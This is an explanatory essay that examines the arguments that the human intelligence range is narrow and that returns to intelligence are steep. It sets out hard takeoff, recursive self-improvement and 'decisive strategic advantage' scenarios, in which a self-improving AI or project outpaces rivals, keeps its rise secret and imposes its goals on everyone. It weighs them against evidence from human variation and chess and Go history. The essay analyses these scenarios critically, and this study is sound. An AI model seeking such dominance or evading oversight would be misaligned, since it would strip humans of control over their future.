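# The claim that the human intelligence range is narrow and that returns to intelligence are steep

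## The two claims and the argument they served

The early case for a sudden takeoff of artificial intelligence rested on two premises. The narrow-range claim is that the distance from the least to the most able human is tiny on the scale of possible minds, so AI will cross it quickly. The steep-returns claim is that a small gain in intelligence brings a disproportionately large gain in power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist in California, argued for both in the 2000s, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought them to a much wider readership in 2014. Anyone who accepts both would expect machines to look stupid for a long time, then overtake every human within weeks, and soon afterwards hold more power than the rest of the world.

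The two premises are independent. Machines might quickly surpass Einstein but gain little from it, because experiments take time and other people own the factories. Or they might take forty years to cross the human range, with each small improvement being very valuable.

### Good's intelligence explosion and the seed AI

Both premises became attached to an older idea. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. His proposal, as summarized in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, was that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, would then spot further improvements, and would quickly leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this the "intelligence explosion". The mechanism is now usually called recursive self-improvement,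 in which AI improves AI and each improvement makes the next one easier to find. The width of the human range did not matter to Good's proposal, because he started from a machine that was already better at design than its designers.

It began to matter once people planned to build such a machine from the bottom up. Yudkowsky's *Sites* (1996), a message to a mailing list, announced a web page meant to drive home the "utter incomprehensibility" of beings smarter than humans. His *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) proposed an institution to bring them about, and the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), followed in July 2000. The Institute intended to do this through a "seed AI", which MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* describes as a program that can improve itself recursively, and so learn to be intelligent without first reaching human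 level. By June 2001 the Institute had published Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which has a section on seed AI. A seed AI starts far below human level and has to pass through the whole human range as it improves, so how long that takes matters a great deal.

An early statement of both claims under the Institute's name is a book chapter that Yudkowsky (2006) circulated in draft, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. The narrow-range claim appears there as a picture: the entire range from village idiot to Einstein "fits into a small dot on the range from amoeba to human". IQ tests, on this view, measure "millimeter height differences among a species of giants". The steep-returns claim stands a few lines away. "Intelligence is the foundation of human power", Yudkowsky wrote, and people who object that intelligence is no match for a gun talk as if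 guns had grown on trees. (The short essay *The Power of Intelligence* makes the same case for lay readers.)

### The diagram

Yudkowsky's lectures in these years included a drawing that his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* reproduces in two versions. The first shows the everyday scale of intelligence, a horizontal line with the village idiot at the left end and Einstein at the right. The second shows the scale Yudkowsky thought people should use for AI, with mouse, chimp, village idiot and Einstein bunched near the left of a long line that continues to the right with no humans beyond Einstein.

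Yudkowsky's grounds for this are anatomical. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he put any genetic differences between them down to "engine tweaks". The 2006 draft gives an evolutionary reason. If an adaptation needs ten genes, each carried independently by half the population, only one organism in 1,024 (2¹⁰) has all ten, and natural selection can barely act on the adaptation. Complex machinery can evolve only if nearly everyone already has the parts it depends on, so individuals within a species share the same machinery and differ in the details.

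At the 2006 Singularity Summit, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, objected to the diagram, saying that "Einstein should be way off on the right". Yudkowsky, who tells the story in the essay, was speechless. He attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap, because someone raised on science fiction reserves the right-hand side for a "Jupiter Brain", a computer the size of a planet. He also concedes that this is generalising from fictional evidence. This is a large concession, because the long empty stretch to the right of Einstein is half of what the drawing conveys, and his main support for it is a list of visible flaws in the human brain, such as people's difficulty multiplying two three-digit numbers in their heads.

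In the published version of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that AI may make an "apparently sharp jump" in intelligence purely because people take the village idiot and Einstein for the two ends of the scale. Everything below a dull human looks merely dumb to them, so an AI could climb steadily past mouse and chimpanzee without impressing anybody, and then go from below the idiot to above Einstein in a month or so. Yudkowsky conceded in 2025 to having misjudged the length of that last stretch. In this account, the AI improves at the same pace throughout, and observers are surprised because they misjudged the scale.

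Bostrom adapted the comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to Brundage's review, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), Bostrom follows Yudkowsky in suggesting that the difference between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the difference between Einstein and a superintelligence. Yudkowsky had instead compared the human range with the gap below it, down to the chimpanzee. Hofstadter could have accepted Bostrom's version while rejecting Yudkowsky's, because Bostrom's leaves open how far Einstein is from the village idiot.

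*Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction for lay readers by the blogger Scott Alexander, is the clearest attempt to add dates to the drawing. It gives various minds made-up scores on two scales, with AI gaining about two points a year and reaching the level of a rat in 2020.

| Mind | Everyday scale | AI reaches it | Evolutionary scale | AI reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat | 10 | 2020 | 30 | 2020 |
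| Chimpanzee | 30 | 2035 | 60 | 2035 |
| Village idiot | 60 | 2050 | 90 | 2050 |
| Average human | 100 | 2070 | 98 | 2054 |
| Einstein | 200 | 2120 | 100 | 2055 |

The crossing time, meaning the calendar time AI takes to go from the bottom to the top of the human range, falls from seventy years to five. The pace of progress is the same in both columns, and only the positions of the labels differ. Alexander prefers the evolutionary scale because evolution took about fifty million years to get from rat-like creatures to chimps, five million from chimps to humans, and no time at all from the average human to Einstein, who was a product of ordinary variation. This is a fair summary of the evolutionary timescale, but the FAQ's only evidence that AI engineering will follow the same proportions is one example, the game of Go.

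### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky and Bostrom never set the whole thing out as a single list. Put together from their texts, it runs as follows.

From similar brains to a fast crossing:

1. All humans have brains of nearly the same design, and a chimpanzee's brain differs from any of them far more than they differ from one another.
2. So the village idiot and Einstein sit almost on the same spot on the scale of possible minds.
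3. AI developers move their systems up that same scale, at a pace that has nothing to do with where humans happen to sit.
4. So AI spends very little time between the idiot and Einstein.
5. Einstein's spot is no ceiling, and AI keeps going.

From a small lead to dominance:

6. Modest changes to an ape's brain gave humans control over every other animal.
7. A modest lead over humans should therefore give an AI a very large gain in power.
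8. An AI above human level can also do AI research, and its improvements to itself widen the lead.
9. The project that gets there first outgrows its rivals before they can catch up, and can then impose its goals on everyone.

The weakest assumption in the first half is that AI developers progress along the same scale on which human brains lie close together. Brains can be similar in design but far apart in what an engineer has to achieve. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, lays out this half of the argument, including the conclusion that AI will cross the human range "in a blink", and then says, "This whole line of reasoning is wrong." The group does not dispute that human brains are very similar, only that AI would therefore cross the human range quickly.

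The claim that returns to intelligence are steep rests mainly on the step from apes to humans. Bostrom opens *Superintelligence* with this step, writing that a "modest advantage in general intelligence" led people to develop language, technology and complex social organisation, and that the advantage compounded. In his 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky reduced the argument to a T-shirt slogan: humans closely resemble chimps in brain design but are far more powerful, so "the upward slope must be really steep". He added that he would not find the argument compelling if the slogan were all there was to it.

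Yudkowsky also pointed to the many visible flaws in human thinking as a reason to expect easy gains beyond the human level. Hanson did not see why flaws should rule out diminishing returns there. Yudkowsky replied that a mind can get past the human level just by correcting them. He thought there was "at least three orders of magnitude speedup" available on the cognitive part of science, counting only the mental work that goes into key insights and leaving out false leads and breaks. Hanson answered that seeing a flaw isn't the same as knowing how to fix it, since one can tell that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to make a car. He also argued that if capacity is measured by something like economic product, and the world contains roughly 10¹⁰ people, then a machine able to take over the world has to be about ten orders of magnitude more capable than one person, and passing Einstein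 is a very small part of that increase.

Brundage's review collects three more doubts about the second half. In 2014, Hanson held that intelligence is just a name for being good at many mental tasks by having many good modules, so there is no one place to improve it and no plausible way for one project to race ahead of the world. Katja Grace, a researcher who analysed Bostrom's book, found surprisingly little evidence that putting more money into a technology makes it advance faster. Her finding bears on Bostrom's model, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of doing so. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspected that exponentially growing complexity might stall AI research and may limit human intelligence too; whales and elephants, for example, have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent.

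### Hard takeoff and decisive strategic advantage

A hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI in hours, weeks or months. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* contrasts it with a soft takeoff, in which an AI improves itself over years or decades. Yudkowsky (2008) made the strong claim in *Recursive Self-Improvement*. He expected a fast, local increase in capability, "AI go FOOM", and defined "fast" as "on a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades". "Local" meant in one AI or one project rather than in the economy as a whole.

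Ten days later, on 11 December 2008, Yudkowsky was less strict, writing that a rise that took two years would "still carry the weight of the argument". His reasoning about speed resembles the diagram, with time on the axis in place of intelligence. A processor running at 2 GHz performs about 10¹⁵ operations one after another in a week and about 10¹⁹ in a century. He argued that this range is narrow on a scale of all possible speeds, and that there is no special reason for a self-improving AI to fall within it. Its rise would probably take less than a week or more than a century. Yudkowsky called this a naive version of the story. It also depends on treating each power of ten as equally likely, with no information about how hard AI research is. Hanson responded that the size of the space of possibilities is not evidence of how easily anyone will find powerful improvements in it.

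The difference between two weeks and two years matters because, as Hanson pointed out, the world might have a year to destroy the AI if a two-year rise became visible after one year. Yudkowsky thought a project might keep its secret that long, which he considered difficult "but hardly unheard-of". Later summaries have kept the looser range, which is harder to test than the 2008 wording. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, for example, puts the process he expected at anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting.

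Even if the human range is narrow, that alone does not imply a takeoff lasting weeks. The evolutionary scale in Alexander's FAQ gives five years from idiot to Einstein, which the FAQ classes as a "moderate" takeoff. To get a fast one, Alexander adds more powerful hardware and self-improvement. His example assumes that an AI makes its first breakthrough in AI research after nine days and that each breakthrough cuts the wait for the next by a tenth. The waits of 9, 8.1, 7.3 days and so on never total more than 9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 90 days, however many breakthroughs there are, and by late March the AI is making one every second. This result depends on the cut staying at a tenth. If each breakthrough is harder to find than the last, the total can be very different, which is why Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, later named the returns on reinvested cognitive work as the key issue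 for any formal model.

In 2008, Yudkowsky listed three T-shirt slogans, about computers doing the research on computers, the steep slope from chimp to human, and the ease of giving an AI a thousand times more hardware. He thought any one of these might be enough for a hard takeoff. The list does not include the narrow-range claim, that the village idiot is close to Einstein in intelligence. Refuting that claim therefore removes one reason to expect a sudden surprise but leaves the case for an intelligence explosion above human level mostly intact.

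A hard takeoff is supposed to lead to a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let one actor achieve complete world domination. The actor may be a state, a company or the AI itself. The usual contrast is a multipolar outcome, which AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* defines as one where superintelligence has arrived and no agent holds most of the resources. A faster takeoff makes a decisive advantage more likely because rivals have less time to catch up. If they are six months behind, a project that goes from human level to far above it in two weeks has no competitors during that time, while one that takes ten years has to compete with all of them.

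### Four things the diagram can mean

The drawing's axis has no unit, and people complained about this from the start. When the essay appeared on Overcoming Bias, the blog that Hanson and Yudkowsky shared, one commenter asked whether Einstein was 20% smarter than him, or three times, or ten times, and said that any of these could be right on some scale. The axis could show at least four quantities: distance in brain design, distance in performance, development time, and headroom, meaning how far performance can rise above the best human.

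Yudkowsky's text mostly discusses brain design, and on this reading the human cluster is tight, but so is the whole left-hand side of the drawing. Another commenter noted that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so a comparison based on shared parts would place mice close to Einstein too.

Anna Salamon, who later worked at the Institute, distinguished design from performance in the same discussion. If the axis measures the design effort needed to build a mind, the gap from chimp to human is obviously far larger than any gap between humans. If it measures what a mind can accomplish, in technology for instance, this is "less obvious". Yudkowsky agreed that the two scales differ in concept but doubted that they would diverge as much as the commenters thought. He also resisted measuring accomplishments at all. If one of two identical Einsteins were locked in an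 asylum while the other did physics, only the free one would look like a genius, though the "generator" in both heads would be the same. The example shows that achievement is a poor guide to native ability, but it doesn't help much with forecasting AI, because people notice, pay for and fear a machine's performance.

Minds with similar designs can perform very differently. Hardly anyone has an innate capacity for theoretical physics, as a third commenter remarked, so a slight difference in the brain followed by years of training can separate a person who does it brilliantly from one who can't do it at all. Systems with no design in common can also perform the same task equally well, as when a pocket calculator and a schoolchild give the same answer to seven times eight.

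The size of a performance gap also doesn't always predict how long engineers will need to close it. People's skill at arithmetic varies widely, from those who struggle with three-digit multiplication to prodigies who do it instantly, yet electronic computers were ahead of all of them almost from the beginning. Two careful drivers, by contrast, may differ by only a fraction of an accident in a lifetime, but engineers may still need years to bring a self-driving car from the worse driver's level to the better one's.

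The fact that machines cross the human range quickly in some skill also doesn't imply that there is much room above it. Any adult can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly. A program reaches that level from beginner in an afternoon and then can't improve any further. In multiplication, there is enormous room above the best human. Another skill might have just as much room, but machines might still take decades to cross the human range.

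Restatements of the narrow-range claim have tended to conflate these meanings. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) lists evolutionary work, number of neurons, brain structure and "performance on various tasks", and reports that the difference between an average person and Einstein is trivial on all of them. That is plausible for the biological measures, but the difference in performance depends on the task and has to be measured.

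The missing unit is also a problem for the steep-returns claim. Suppose the village idiot scores 90 and Einstein 100, as in the FAQ, and each extra point doubles a person's scientific output. Einstein then produces 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much as the idiot, so the range is narrow and the returns are steep. Now define a new scale whose value is 2 raised to the old score. Einstein's score is now 1,024 times the idiot's, and output is proportional to intelligence. The range has become wide and the returns ordinary, though nothing about either man has changed. So nobody can use Einstein's achievements as proof of steep returns and also describe the human range as narrow in performance. Both claims are testable only with a measure of the input that doesn't come from the output, such as months of AI development, computing power, or brain size.

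## How much people differ when their brains are so alike

Both sides accept Yudkowsky's premise that human brains share one design, but they disagree about how much people with such similar brains can differ in what they do. This makes human variation the obvious first test of the narrow-range claim.

### The evidence for a wide range

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that the human range is wide compared with the space below it. A person in a coma fails at nearly every mental task, and the group's impression is that people perform at every level from there up to the world champion's, so that even at recognising a cat some do only slightly better than if they were unconscious. This is probably true but of limited use, because it counts severe illness and injury as part of the human range, whereas the village idiot in Yudkowsky's drawing is presumably healthy.

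The distance from mediocre to excellent matters more. In one year's Putnam, a mathematics competition for North American undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored nothing and somebody scored 100. By a common but disputed estimate, programmers differ tenfold in productivity. These people had all chosen the field and were probably better at it than average, so the gap across the whole population should be larger still. AI Impacts adds that the fastest runners cover 100 metres twice as fast as mediocre ones and a mile four times as fast, though their bodies are nearly identical in design. (The second figure looks too high. Four times the record for the mile is about fifteen minutes, which is a brisk walk.)

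The best evidence on the list concerns scientists. AI Impacts credits William Shockley with finding that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the bottom ones. But in the abstract of the original paper, *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), Shockley reports that some individuals produced new science at least fifty times as fast as others, based on a count of their publications.

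Shockley also had an explanation, which a blog post for ecologists, *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers*, sets out. To publish a paper, a scientist has to clear eight hurdles:

1. think of a good problem
2. work on it
3. recognise a worthwhile result
4. decide when to stop and write up
5. write adequately
6. profit from criticism
7. submit the paper to a journal
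8. persist in making changes

If each hurdle has its own probability of success, a scientist's rate of publication is proportional to the product of the eight probabilities. Someone who is 50% better than average at every hurdle will publish about 26 times (1.5⁸) as much as the average. An advantage of only 63% at each hurdle is enough to produce Shockley's fifty-fold gap. Multiplying many factors also produces the log-normal distribution that Shockley found, in which most people publish little and a few publish a great deal.

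The number of papers someone publishes is a doubtful measure of ability, however. Readers of the blog post pointed out that a scientist who wins recognition early gets more money and better colleagues, which lead to more papers and more recognition. That feedback would produce a lopsided distribution of papers even among people of equal ability. The post's author conceded that this explanation may be correct, but preferred the hurdles explanation, partly because it is more hopeful.

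AI Impacts similarly concedes that, for its whole list, it does not know how common such large multipliers are, or how much they reflect general cognitive ability, learning, non-cognitive skills or a mixture of unrelated talents. Training is a particular problem. In *Clocking the Mind* (2006), the psychologist Arthur Jensen proposed as a law that differences in performance grow with practice unless the task has an artificially low ceiling. If he was right, trained adults will differ more than the same people did as beginners. Picking out the most successful scientists after the fact also selects for luck. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), an informal review that tried to isolate the predictable part of such differences, judged them important but often oversold.

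Workers' output varies much less in ordinary jobs than in research. Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990), in *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, found that the standard deviation of output was about 19% of the average in simple jobs, 32% in moderately complex ones and 48% in the most complex, with considerably higher values in sales. If output follows a bell curve, a worker who is better than about 98% of colleagues (two standard deviations above the average) produces about 1.4 times the average in a simple job and about twice the average in one of the most complex. Both figures are far below fifty times the average, though the full range must be wider because employers have already turned away or dismissed many of the weakest workers.

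### Wechsler's small ratios

In *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935), the American psychologist David Wechsler, who later devised the best-known adult intelligence tests, argued that the range of human abilities is small. He began by comparing Einstein with the idiot, as Yudkowsky did seventy years later, and wrote that by this comparison the range "appears well nigh limitless".

Wechsler collected some ninety sets of measurements, on groups of about 200 to nearly 100,000 people. In each he took the second and the 999th person in every thousand and divided the larger figure by the smaller. He left out the first and the thousandth to guard against errors at the extremes. The psychologist William Stephenson, who reviewed the book, listed these ratios among others:

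| Measure | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Calcium in the blood | 1.26 |
| Neck circumference | 1.53 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| Intelligence quotient | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| Hard learning (a substitution test) | 3.81 |

For the height of American soldiers the ratio was 1.28. (The review prints the two heights as 152.6 and 164.9 cm, which give 1.08. A height of 194.9 cm would give 1.28, so one digit is probably a misprint.)

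These figures are the best support the narrow-range claim has from human data, but they have weaknesses. Many of the measures are bodily, and the body can't tolerate much variation in some of them. A person couldn't survive at twice the normal temperature, for example. The ratios also tend to rise as the task becomes more complex, and physics is much more complex than card sorting. Finally, the method leaves out people as exceptional as Einstein, who are far rarer than one in a thousand (about eight million people worldwide).

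Stephenson agreed that people differ less than they imagine, but he pointed to an intelligence test that University College London gave to some 400 entrants each year. The second and 999th in a thousand scored 50 and 400, an eightfold difference among people who were all applying to a university. Candidates had a fixed time for each question, and the slow ones ran out of time on nearly all of them, so a test with more questions would widen the gap further. He wrote that everything depended on what one takes to be "units of amount".

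But Wechsler's small ratios are compatible with Shockley's large ones. If two scientists differ by a factor of two, a typical ratio in Wechsler's data, at each of Shockley's eight hurdles, their output differs by a factor of 2⁸, or 256. According to Stephenson's review, Wechsler himself thought that a genius and a merely superior person differ very little in capacity, but that this slight difference leads to a vast difference in what they produce. In the terms of the later debate, he accepted both a narrow range and steep returns.

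### Why "narrow" needs a unit

A ratio is meaningful only on a scale with a true zero. Wechsler's ratio of 1.04 for body temperature, for example, matches temperatures of 36 and 37.4 °C. The same temperatures give a ratio of 1.03 in Fahrenheit (96.8 and 99.3 °F) and 1.005 in kelvins, which start from absolute zero.

IQ has the same defect in a worse form, because it has no equivalent of the kelvin. Test publishers work out where a person stands among others of the same age, then convert that rank into a score on a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The second and 999th people in a thousand score roughly 55 and 145, a ratio of 2.6. If the publishers had chosen 1,000 as the average, the same people would score 955 and 1,045, a ratio of 1.09. Nobody can learn from IQ scores whether Einstein was twice as intelligent as his neighbour or a hundred times. (Testers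 in Wechsler's day often divided a child's mental age by the real one. That scale has a zero, but nothing guarantees that its steps are equal.)

Wechsler used "capacity" to mean volume, like the amount of air a person's lungs can hold. In Genetics and Human Agency's *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*, the psychologist Eric Turkheimer disagrees with Wechsler's conclusion about intelligence and considers the chapter a turning point in the history of IQ testing. Intelligence has no unit comparable to the litres used to measure lung capacity.

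Jensen proposed using time as the measure. He complained that nearly all measurement in psychology only ranks people, whereas response time has a true zero, so one person can take 1.2 times as long as another. But even with a sound unit, the size of the gap between two people on one task doesn't determine its size on another. Suppose Anna takes ten seconds over each step of a calculation and Ben takes twelve. A hard exam problem has 100 steps, so Anna needs 1,000 seconds on average and Ben needs 1,200. Each person's total time varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 60 seconds, and the examiner stops them after 1,080 seconds.

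Anna's average time is 1.33 standard deviations below the limit, so she has a 91% chance of finishing. Ben's is two standard deviations above it, so he has a 2.3% chance. Their times per step differ by a factor of only 1.2, but their probabilities of solving the problem differ by a factor of 40, and their odds (ten to one in favor for Anna, about 43 to one against for Ben) differ by a factor of more than 400. If the examiner allows 1,500 seconds, both almost always finish and the gap disappears, even though neither works any faster.

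*How many OOMs of compute span the human range?* (an OOM is an order of magnitude, or factor of ten), by the pseudonymous writer tickybob (2025), tries to measure the range in a neutral unit, the number of brain cells. It starts from the finding that the number of neurons in the human cortex has a standard deviation of 10 to 17% of the average. Brain volume, a rough stand-in for neuron count, explains perhaps 5% of the variance in test scores. To explain all of it, the standard deviation would have to be √(1 ÷ 0.05), or 4.47, times as large, which turns 17% into 76%. The most able of ten billion people should be about 6.5 standard deviations above the average, and would therefore have the equivalent of 1 + 0.76 × 6.5, or about six, times the average number of neurons. Training a language model well takes about 36 times the computing power if the model is six times as large, which is slightly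 less than the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4. On that basis, the upper half of the human range is narrow, and AI developers would cross it in a few years at most.

The estimate depends heavily on the bell curve. The same formula reaches zero neurons at 1.3 standard deviations below the average, so about 9% of humanity would have a negative number of neurons. One commenter suggested that the ingredients of intelligence may multiply, as Shockley's hurdles do, so that a serious fault in any one ruins the whole. Applying the 76% to the logarithm of the neuron count removes the negative counts, but the genius then has e^(0.76 × 6.5), or about 140, times the typical number. Tickybob answered that test scores do follow something close to a bell curve, but, as another commenter replied, that is because the publishers make them follow one.

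### Broken machines

Whatever its size, the spread in intelligence among people may reveal little about how hard it is to build a better mind, as Katja Grace argued for AI Impacts in 2015. She wrote that the smartest people could have better copies of the same brain design rather than a better design. Her analogy is a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. An inventor whose home-made car is almost as fast as the slowest of them would be wrong to expect to catch up with the rest soon if the slow ones are rocket cars with broken fuel tanks. Repairing a tank takes an afternoon, while getting from the first car to a rocket car took about two centuries.

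Harmful mutations would break brains in this way. They appear in every generation, and natural selection removes them at a rate that depends on how much harm they do. In the textbook model, a harmful variant that arises in one gene copy in 100,000 each generation and reduces its carriers' offspring by 1% settles at a frequency of about one in 1,000 (0.00001 ÷ 0.01). If 5,000 genes matter to the brain and everyone has two copies of each, the average person carries ten such variants and most people carry between four and sixteen, so some brains work better than others. People would differ in ability however hard it was for an engineer to improve the brain's design, because the calculation doesn't include that difficulty.

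Grace's most extreme example is a dead person, whose brain closely resembles a living one. AI matched the abilities of dead people long ago, but did not quickly go on to match those of living people. A commenter objected that dead brains lack the electrical activity that matters most, and Grace replied that this was her point, because similar structure is not enough. The same commenter asked whether computers might quickly become better copies of one design. Grace thought this unlikely, since it would be strange for researchers to have a good design and only broken versions of it. Language models have weakened that reply. A model has the same number of artificial neurons before and after training, as a reader of tickybob's post noted, but its abilities go from nothing to very high. Developers who train an existing design for longer or on better data are doing something like repairing a broken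 version of a good design.

Large genetic studies since 2015 have linked differences in test scores to a great many common variants, each with a tiny effect, much as with height. Rare harmful mutations no longer look like the main explanation, though they may still contribute, since common variants account for only part of the variation that twin studies attribute to genes.

The two accounts differ on how far intelligence could rise above that of the best human. If people differ mainly in how much damage they carry, the most able already have nearly undamaged brains, and going much further would take a new design. But if the differences come from thousands of small effects adding up, nobody has come near the best combination. Suppose 10,000 variants each help or don't, like independent coin tosses. The average person has 5,000 helpful ones, with a standard deviation of 50 (√10,000 ÷ 2), so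 a person with all 10,000 would be a hundred standard deviations above average. The physicist Stephen Hsu has suggested that genetic engineering could achieve a gain of about that size. No one knows whether the effects would keep adding up so far outside the range of living people.

### Alexander's other explanations

Scott Alexander, who had put dates on the narrow-range claim in his FAQ, changed his mind in 2017 after reading Grace's evidence that programs took decades to get from mediocre to champion level at games such as chess. On Slate Star Codex, he accepted that mutations could make people differ, but thought this left the main puzzle unsolved. The gap between a mouse and an average person still seemed immeasurably greater than the gap between that person and Einstein, yet machines took a long time to cross the smaller gap. He considered three other explanations.

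Perhaps the brain evolved for other tasks, and people can only play chess by using it in a slow, improvised way. Alexander compares this to a child whose parents have locked her expensive gaming computer so that it only runs Minecraft, and who builds a calculator out of Minecraft blocks to do her homework. Chess skill would then vary widely because chess is unnatural, with weak players using almost none of their brain's power on it and strong players using a good deal more. Alexander's counterexample was driving, which relies on seeing and moving, tasks the brain did evolve for. In 2017, self-driving cars seemed to him stuck between the worst human drivers and the best. They have since improved, and the robotaxi company Waymo's own safety analyses report far fewer injury crashes for its cars than for human drivers. But their progress through the human range was slow even though driving is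 a natural skill, which supports his objection.

His second idea was that machines are far above people at some parts of a task and far below them at others, and so land in the human range on average. A self-driving car has faster reflexes than any person but may cope badly with ice. Alexander thought this was true, but was surprised that the average fell inside the human range so often.

The explanation he found most convincing, and most shocking, was that the everyday picture is right after all. He imagined a scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimp 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Humans score so far above other animals on this scale that a person can be much less intelligent than Einstein and still much more intelligent than a chimp. An AI project that reached the chimp's score in five years and kept gaining four points a year would take another 7.5 years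 to reach the village idiot's score and a further 37.5 to reach Einstein's.

The scores are invented, and Alexander's attempt to support them with brain sizes is weak. In a sample of 46 men, brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a difference of 450. He said this was about the same as the gap between the smallest of those brains and a chimp's, but chimp brains measure 275 to 500 cubic centimetres, so that gap is 550 to 775. He also tried the encephalization quotient, which adjusts brain size for body size and is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimps and 7.5 for humans. He didn't know whether to compare these values by ratio, which makes the step from mouse to chimp larger (five times against three), or by subtraction, which makes the step from chimp to human larger (five points against two).

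### Small differences in brains, large differences in results

If Alexander's third explanation is right, it weakens the claim that the human range is narrow but supports the claim that returns to intelligence are steep. Steady progress in AI would take a long time to cross a wide human range, in scientific planning or political judgement as much as in chess. Evolution had little time to produce the difference between chimps and humans, so a very large gain in ability must have come from fairly little change. Alexander compared intelligence to a hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but, once invented, can be made bigger by adding more hydrogen.

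The same reasoning applies within the human species. The more alike two people's brains are, and the further apart their results, the larger the effect of a small brain difference must be. If Shockley's fifty-fold gap shows that human performance varies widely, it is also evidence of steep returns to intelligence, provided that the gap comes from the brain. If it comes from ten years of practice or a well-funded laboratory, it is evidence of steep returns to practice or funding.

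Evidence that small changes can harm a brain supports steep returns less than evidence that they can improve one. A computer can stop working because one wire is cut, even though adding a wire wouldn't double its speed. If harmful mutations explain most of the spread in intelligence, small changes can greatly reduce a brain's ability, but it remains open whether they can add much to a healthy one. The common variants are stronger support for steep returns because they suggest that many small changes, none of them a new invention, can raise ability above the average and perhaps above that of anyone who has lived.

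Shockley's multiplication could also make progress in AI look sudden from outside. A system that does very well at seven hurdles but almost always fails the eighth would publish almost nothing. Raising its chance of success at the eighth from 1% to 50% would multiply its output by fifty, though only one ability had changed. A machine could therefore spend decades below the weakest human scientist and then abruptly pass the best one, even if human scientists differ enormously in output.

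## Chess and Go programs took decades from beginner to champion

Board games are a good test of whether AI crosses the human range quickly, because people and programs can play each other and be rated on the same scale. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the crossing time at about 49 years. The crossing starts in 1957 with a program that Alex Bernstein wrote for an IBM mainframe. It was probably the first program to play complete games, and it played at about 800 Elo, the level of a human beginner. The crossing ends in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list. The best human rating until then was Garry Kasparov's 2851, and the highest ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, reached in 2014.

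Many people would say chess programs reached champion level in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match. By that date, going from beginner to champion took 40 years. AI Impacts preferred 2006 because the winner of a single match isn't necessarily the stronger player.

The start date is less certain, because it comes from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source, and another unsourced chart has a machine above 1,000 points in about 1950. But the conclusion hardly depends on the start date. The blog post *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses the Swedish list from its first year, 1984, when the top home machine had 1631 points, slightly more than an average player. Programs on that list passed the best humans in about 2005. So the upper 60% of the human range alone took about 21 years, during which anyone could buy the machines and watch them improve.

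Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimated that Go programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner level to better than any human. Early programs rarely entered human tournaments, so she relied on informed guesses from David Fotland, who wrote one of the best early programs, and from a Go wiki. These suggest that programs were better than beginners by 1987. The end date of 2017 is based on two results. In May of that year AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player. In October DeepMind announced a new version, AlphaGo Zero, that had beaten the May version in 89 games out of 100. If the May version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke, which seems safe to assume because it won their match, then AlphaGo Zero was better than any human.

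The group made the same kind of estimate for other tasks. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) covers the years from Arthur Samuel's program, which he demonstrated on television in 1956, to Chinook. In 1994, Chinook drew six games with the champion Marion Tinsley before illness forced him to withdraw. Korzekwa's *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) looks at a video game in which players command armies in real time. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image* (2020) covers a contest in which a program has five guesses at what a photograph shows.

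| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 years |
| English draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 years |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 years |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 21 years |
| ImageNet | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |

The StarCraft figure is the least certain. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional in December 2018, but he was ranked about thirteenth in the world, so the program may not yet have crossed the whole human range. Many observers also complained that it won by controlling its units faster and more accurately than any human can. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) mostly agreed with them.

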